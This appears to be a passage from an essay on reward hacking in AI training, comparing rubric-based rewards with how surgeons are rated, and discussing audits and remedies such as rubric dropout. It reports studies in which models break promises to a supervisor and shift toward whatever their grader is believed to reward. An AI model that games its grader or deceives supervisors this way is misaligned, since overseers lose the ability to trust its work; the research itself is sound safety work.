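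In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

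They used two versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training:

| Version | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | When it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests about style, later versions also tended to follow the grader's preference more, though the trend varied between tests. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tasks raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

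The documents probably had side effects. Both sets made the early version break fewer promises, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing the two sets largely controls for this, since both discussed honesty. The results do not show how a model with safety training would behave.

### How surgeons differ from AI learners

Surgeons care about more than their scores, which distinguishes them from a model trained on a reward alone. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, used Pennsylvania's report cards to separate surgeons' wish to do well from their interest in profit. Surgeons' response to information that was new to them and unrelated to patient demand was four times as large as their response to profit incentives. A surgeon who learns that her results are poor may therefore try to operate better even if no patient sees the report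 card.

Surgeons also operate in fairly similar ways, because they have had similar teachers, work on much the same anatomy and have colleagues in the room who would object to anything bizarre. Designers write rating forms for these kinds of performance, and researchers test the forms on them. A language model can produce answers unlike anything an expert has marked, and the criteria and the judge may not work properly on those answers.

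The number of attempts also differs. A Japanese hernia candidate submits three videos, while the model that Gunjal and colleagues trained would have made about 320,000 scored attempts in one pass through its data. The model can fail without harming anyone, but a surgeon who tried odd techniques to see which impressed the raters would be experimenting on patients.

For these reasons, a rating that measures surgeons' skill well may still fail as a reward. If Dranove and colleagues are right, even people with a professional duty to patients and few chances to experiment sometimes improved their figures in ways that harmed patients.

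### Asking the experts again

AI developers can correct a reward much faster than surgeons can design a new assessment form, which takes more than a year for one operation. A developer can show experts a model's latest answers, correct the judge or the criteria, and resume training from an earlier version.

Exploitation also becomes easier to find as it spreads. A small audit will probably miss a feature that appears in one answer out of 500. Once training has put that feature in 40% of answers, a random sample of ten has a 99% chance of including at least one answer with it. An expert still has to recognise it as a fault, but a recurring feature is easier to notice than a single odd answer.

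Comparing whole answers would catch problems that the criteria miss. If physicians had shared the panel's 78.4% preference for the original medical model, about 25 blind comparisons, or a few hours of work, would usually have been enough to detect that the trained model was worse. Detecting a 60% preference would take about 200 comparisons.

Developers can also make the reward harder to exploit between audits. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes removing a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model never has a fixed target. On unfamiliar questions, this raised the score from a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty criteria before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop training by measuring how much a model's answers depend on seeing the criteria. In their runs, this measure peaked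 within 100 steps of the panel's highest marks, while the weaker judge's marks kept rising to the end.

These remedies work only on faults that someone can recognise. If physicians share a preference for confident answers, collecting new comparisons from them will keep rewarding confidence.

Retraining may also fail with a model that tailors its answers to its grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that the model could learn what the new judge rewards and keep the habit of looking for whatever its grader rewards. Its answers would then satisfy each new panel of experts as long as the model expected that panel to grade them.
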